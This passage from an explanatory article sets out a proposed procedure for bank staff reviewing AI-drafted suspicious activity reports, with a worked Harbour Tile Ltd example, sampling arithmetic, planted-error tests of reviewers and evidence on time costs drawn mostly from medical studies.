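Before opening the draft, the reviewer should look at the customer's profile and transactions and write a sentence or two on whether the activity looks suspicious, and why. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts at the Singapore bank OCBC said a model's explanations helped them form an initial hypothesis faster. But the model may then shape that hypothesis. The same paper cites a study in which over 90% of non-experts found similar narratives convincing.

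The reviewer then confirms the customer's identity, using the customer number, the company's registration number and the owners' dates of birth. The reviewer can't reliably tell Harbour Tile Ltd from Harbour Tiling Ltd, or one Maria Lindqvist from another, by name. If the records belong to a different person or company, the reviewer can stop there and send the case back.

The reviewer should check every amount, date and party against the system that first recorded it, such as the payments system. The retrieved extract may lack a transfer or have the payer and payee reversed, so checking against it isn't enough. The reviewer should also recalculate each total and multiple.

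The reviewer reads the outcome of every alert. If the database shows no outcome, the reviewer looks in the case folder or asks the team that investigates alerts, because a blank field may only mean that nobody linked the analyst's note.

The reviewer next puts the draft aside and searches the full file for facts that weaken the suspicion, including any the customer would cite in its own defence. An importer might cite invoices, shipping documents, a new contract or an earlier explanation of a busy season. This search needs to be a separate task, because a sentence-by-sentence check does not reveal omissions. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports that omissions were the most common error in 800 ordinary emergency radiology reports. Software could help find them. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that extracts the key facts from a witness's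 testimony and lists those that a summary leaves out. A bank would have to run such a tool on the full file, because otherwise the tool would miss the same documents as the drafting model.

The reviewer next checks that the draft separates inference from record. Any event it reports, such as a phone call, needs a record, and any conclusion needs wording such as "appears" and the facts it rests on. Doctors seem to find conclusions the least reliable part of an AI draft. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they edited the assessment and plan section most heavily.

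The reviewer decides whether to file only after these checks, by comparing the evidence with the view they wrote down at the start. Any change from that view should be based on a specific record. A polished draft SAR can make filing feel like the default, so the decision should rest on the corrected facts.

Finally, the bank saves the original draft, the final text and the reason for each change. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers used the edits from 200 medical encounters to find what AI drafts got wrong. Changes to facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), were more common than changes of style (7.2%). A bank could use its own record to find recurring faults.

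### The Harbour Tile draft under review

The table shows what each check finds in the original Harbour Tile draft and whether the check is based on evidence or judgement. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from outside banking.

| Check | What it finds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | No error: the records belong to Harbour Tile Ltd | Judgement |
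| Check amounts, dates and parties at source | Receipts were 5.2 times the expected level, not fifty | Evidence that models misstate figures and that checkers do better with records |
| Open the outcome of every alert | An analyst cleared the sanctions alert as a false match | Judgement |
| Search for facts that weaken the suspicion | The company supplied invoices for ten of the 14 transfers | Evidence that people miss omissions; judgement about the remedy |
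| Separate inference from record | Nobody recorded asking the company to explain its payments | Judgement, with some support from doctors' edits |
| Decide independently whether to file | Four transfers have no invoice, and nearly all the money went to one recipient | Experiments on deciding before seeing advice |
| Record what changed | Two of the four faults trace back to one unlinked case folder | Judgement |

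The invoices need a closer look before anyone relies on them, because a launderer can forge an invoice. The reviewer would compare their amounts, dates and payers with the ten transfers, and might also check that the goods fit a tile importer's business. Even if all ten hold up, the other four transfers and the quick payments to Calder Trading may still justify a report. If the bank files one, the main part of the narrative could read:

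> In May 2026 the company received $412,500 in 14 transfers from three senders and sent $398,000 to Calder Trading. The amount received was 5.2 times the company's expected monthly turnover. The company supplied invoices for ten of the 14 transfers. The bank's file contains no invoice for the other four and no record that the bank asked about them.

The cleared alert probably belongs in the bank's own file, not in this narrative. An officer who saw the word "sanctions" might remember it and forget that the match was false.

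### Full review, sampling and a second reviewer

Checking every claim in every draft is expensive, and a bank may want to check only a sample of its routine narratives. Sampling measures quality but corrects few of the errors. Suppose 220 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. From a perfect review of a random 10%, the bank would learn that its system needs work, but the review would find only about 22 of the flawed drafts and leave about 198 in the files.

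*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a study that used sampling to measure errors. Over two months, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help create 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They recorded omissions and hallucinations, among other errors, and rated how much harm each could cause if left uncorrected. A bank could rate severity in the same way, since an invented sanctions listing matters more than a wrong joining date.

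Checking only a sample of drafts seems defensible for internal summaries of low-risk customers, provided that somebody checks a draft in full before using it in a serious decision. It is much harder to defend for narratives that go to the authorities, because the bank is legally responsible for them. Sparing low-risk files is also circular, because a draft that leaves out an open alert can help to keep a customer in the low-risk group, where nobody checks the draft. The bank should therefore choose which drafts to check using fields from its own systems, such as open alerts and the country of each payment, and not the draft's description of the customer.

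A second reviewer should probably be given a different task from the first, such as searching the full file for facts in the customer's favour without seeing the draft. This is a judgement, and it makes most sense for high-risk cases or those in which a mistake would be hard to undo. If two reviewers did the same check independently and each found 80% of errors, as the less senior radiologists did, together they would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But reviewers are seldom independent. If both have only the retrieved context, both will miss the invoices, and each may check less carefully in the belief that the other will catch any mistakes.

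### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A bank can test its reviewers with planted errors, just as it can test a judge model. Some of these should be omissions, such as a deleted sentence about invoices. The share of planted errors that reviewers find also gives an estimate of the genuine ones they miss:

genuine errors in total ≈ genuine errors found / share of planted errors found

Suppose reviewers check 100 drafts containing 40 planted errors. They find 28 of the planted errors, or 70%, along with 35 genuine ones. The estimated total of genuine errors is 35/0.70, or 50, so about 15 remain unfound. With only 40 planted errors, the margin on the 70% is about 14 percentage points, so the estimated total of genuine errors ranges from about 42 to 63.

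The formula assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally easy to find. A reviewer's success at finding transposed digits would be little evidence of their ability to find missing invoices, so the bank should report a separate rate for each kind of error. Reviewers who know they are taking a test may also look harder than usual. The emergency radiology study had a higher density of errors than real reports do, and its researchers warn that the resulting scores reflect performance under stress, not the ordinary frequency of mistakes.

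Unannounced tests in live work would be more realistic, but a planted error that a reviewer misses could reach the authorities. It is safer to run the tests on closed cases in a separate copy of the system. Staff should know that such tests take place. A bank that uses the results to improve its tools and training will probably get more cooperation than one that uses them mainly to punish people.

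### Does checking cost more than writing?

Correcting an AI draft can take as much time as the draft saved. Naik and colleagues found this with drafts from directly prompted models, and evidence from medicine is similar. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which access to GPT-4 drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than it would take to write them.

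People's impressions of how much time AI drafts save are unreliable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Unwanted drafts also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at one New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The drafting system wrote replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. A bank could avoid some of this waste by having the AI draft a SAR only after an investigator thinks the case may need one.

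Some of the checking is work an investigator would also have to do when writing the narrative by hand, such as looking up the same transfers, opening the same alerts and searching the same folders. Comparing the time the two methods take is fair only if both narratives are checked to the same standard. A draft approved in five minutes may seem to save time only because nobody opened the case folder.

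*For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, but a SAR may cover hundreds of transfers, so a bank can't rely on medical figures to decide how much time to allow. It could instead randomly assign perhaps 100 comparable cases to writing by hand or to AI drafting with full review. It would time each case from opening to final text, then have people with the full file count the remaining errors without knowing which method produced each narrative. If the AI drafts were faster but left more errors, the bank could weigh the time saved against the additional errors.
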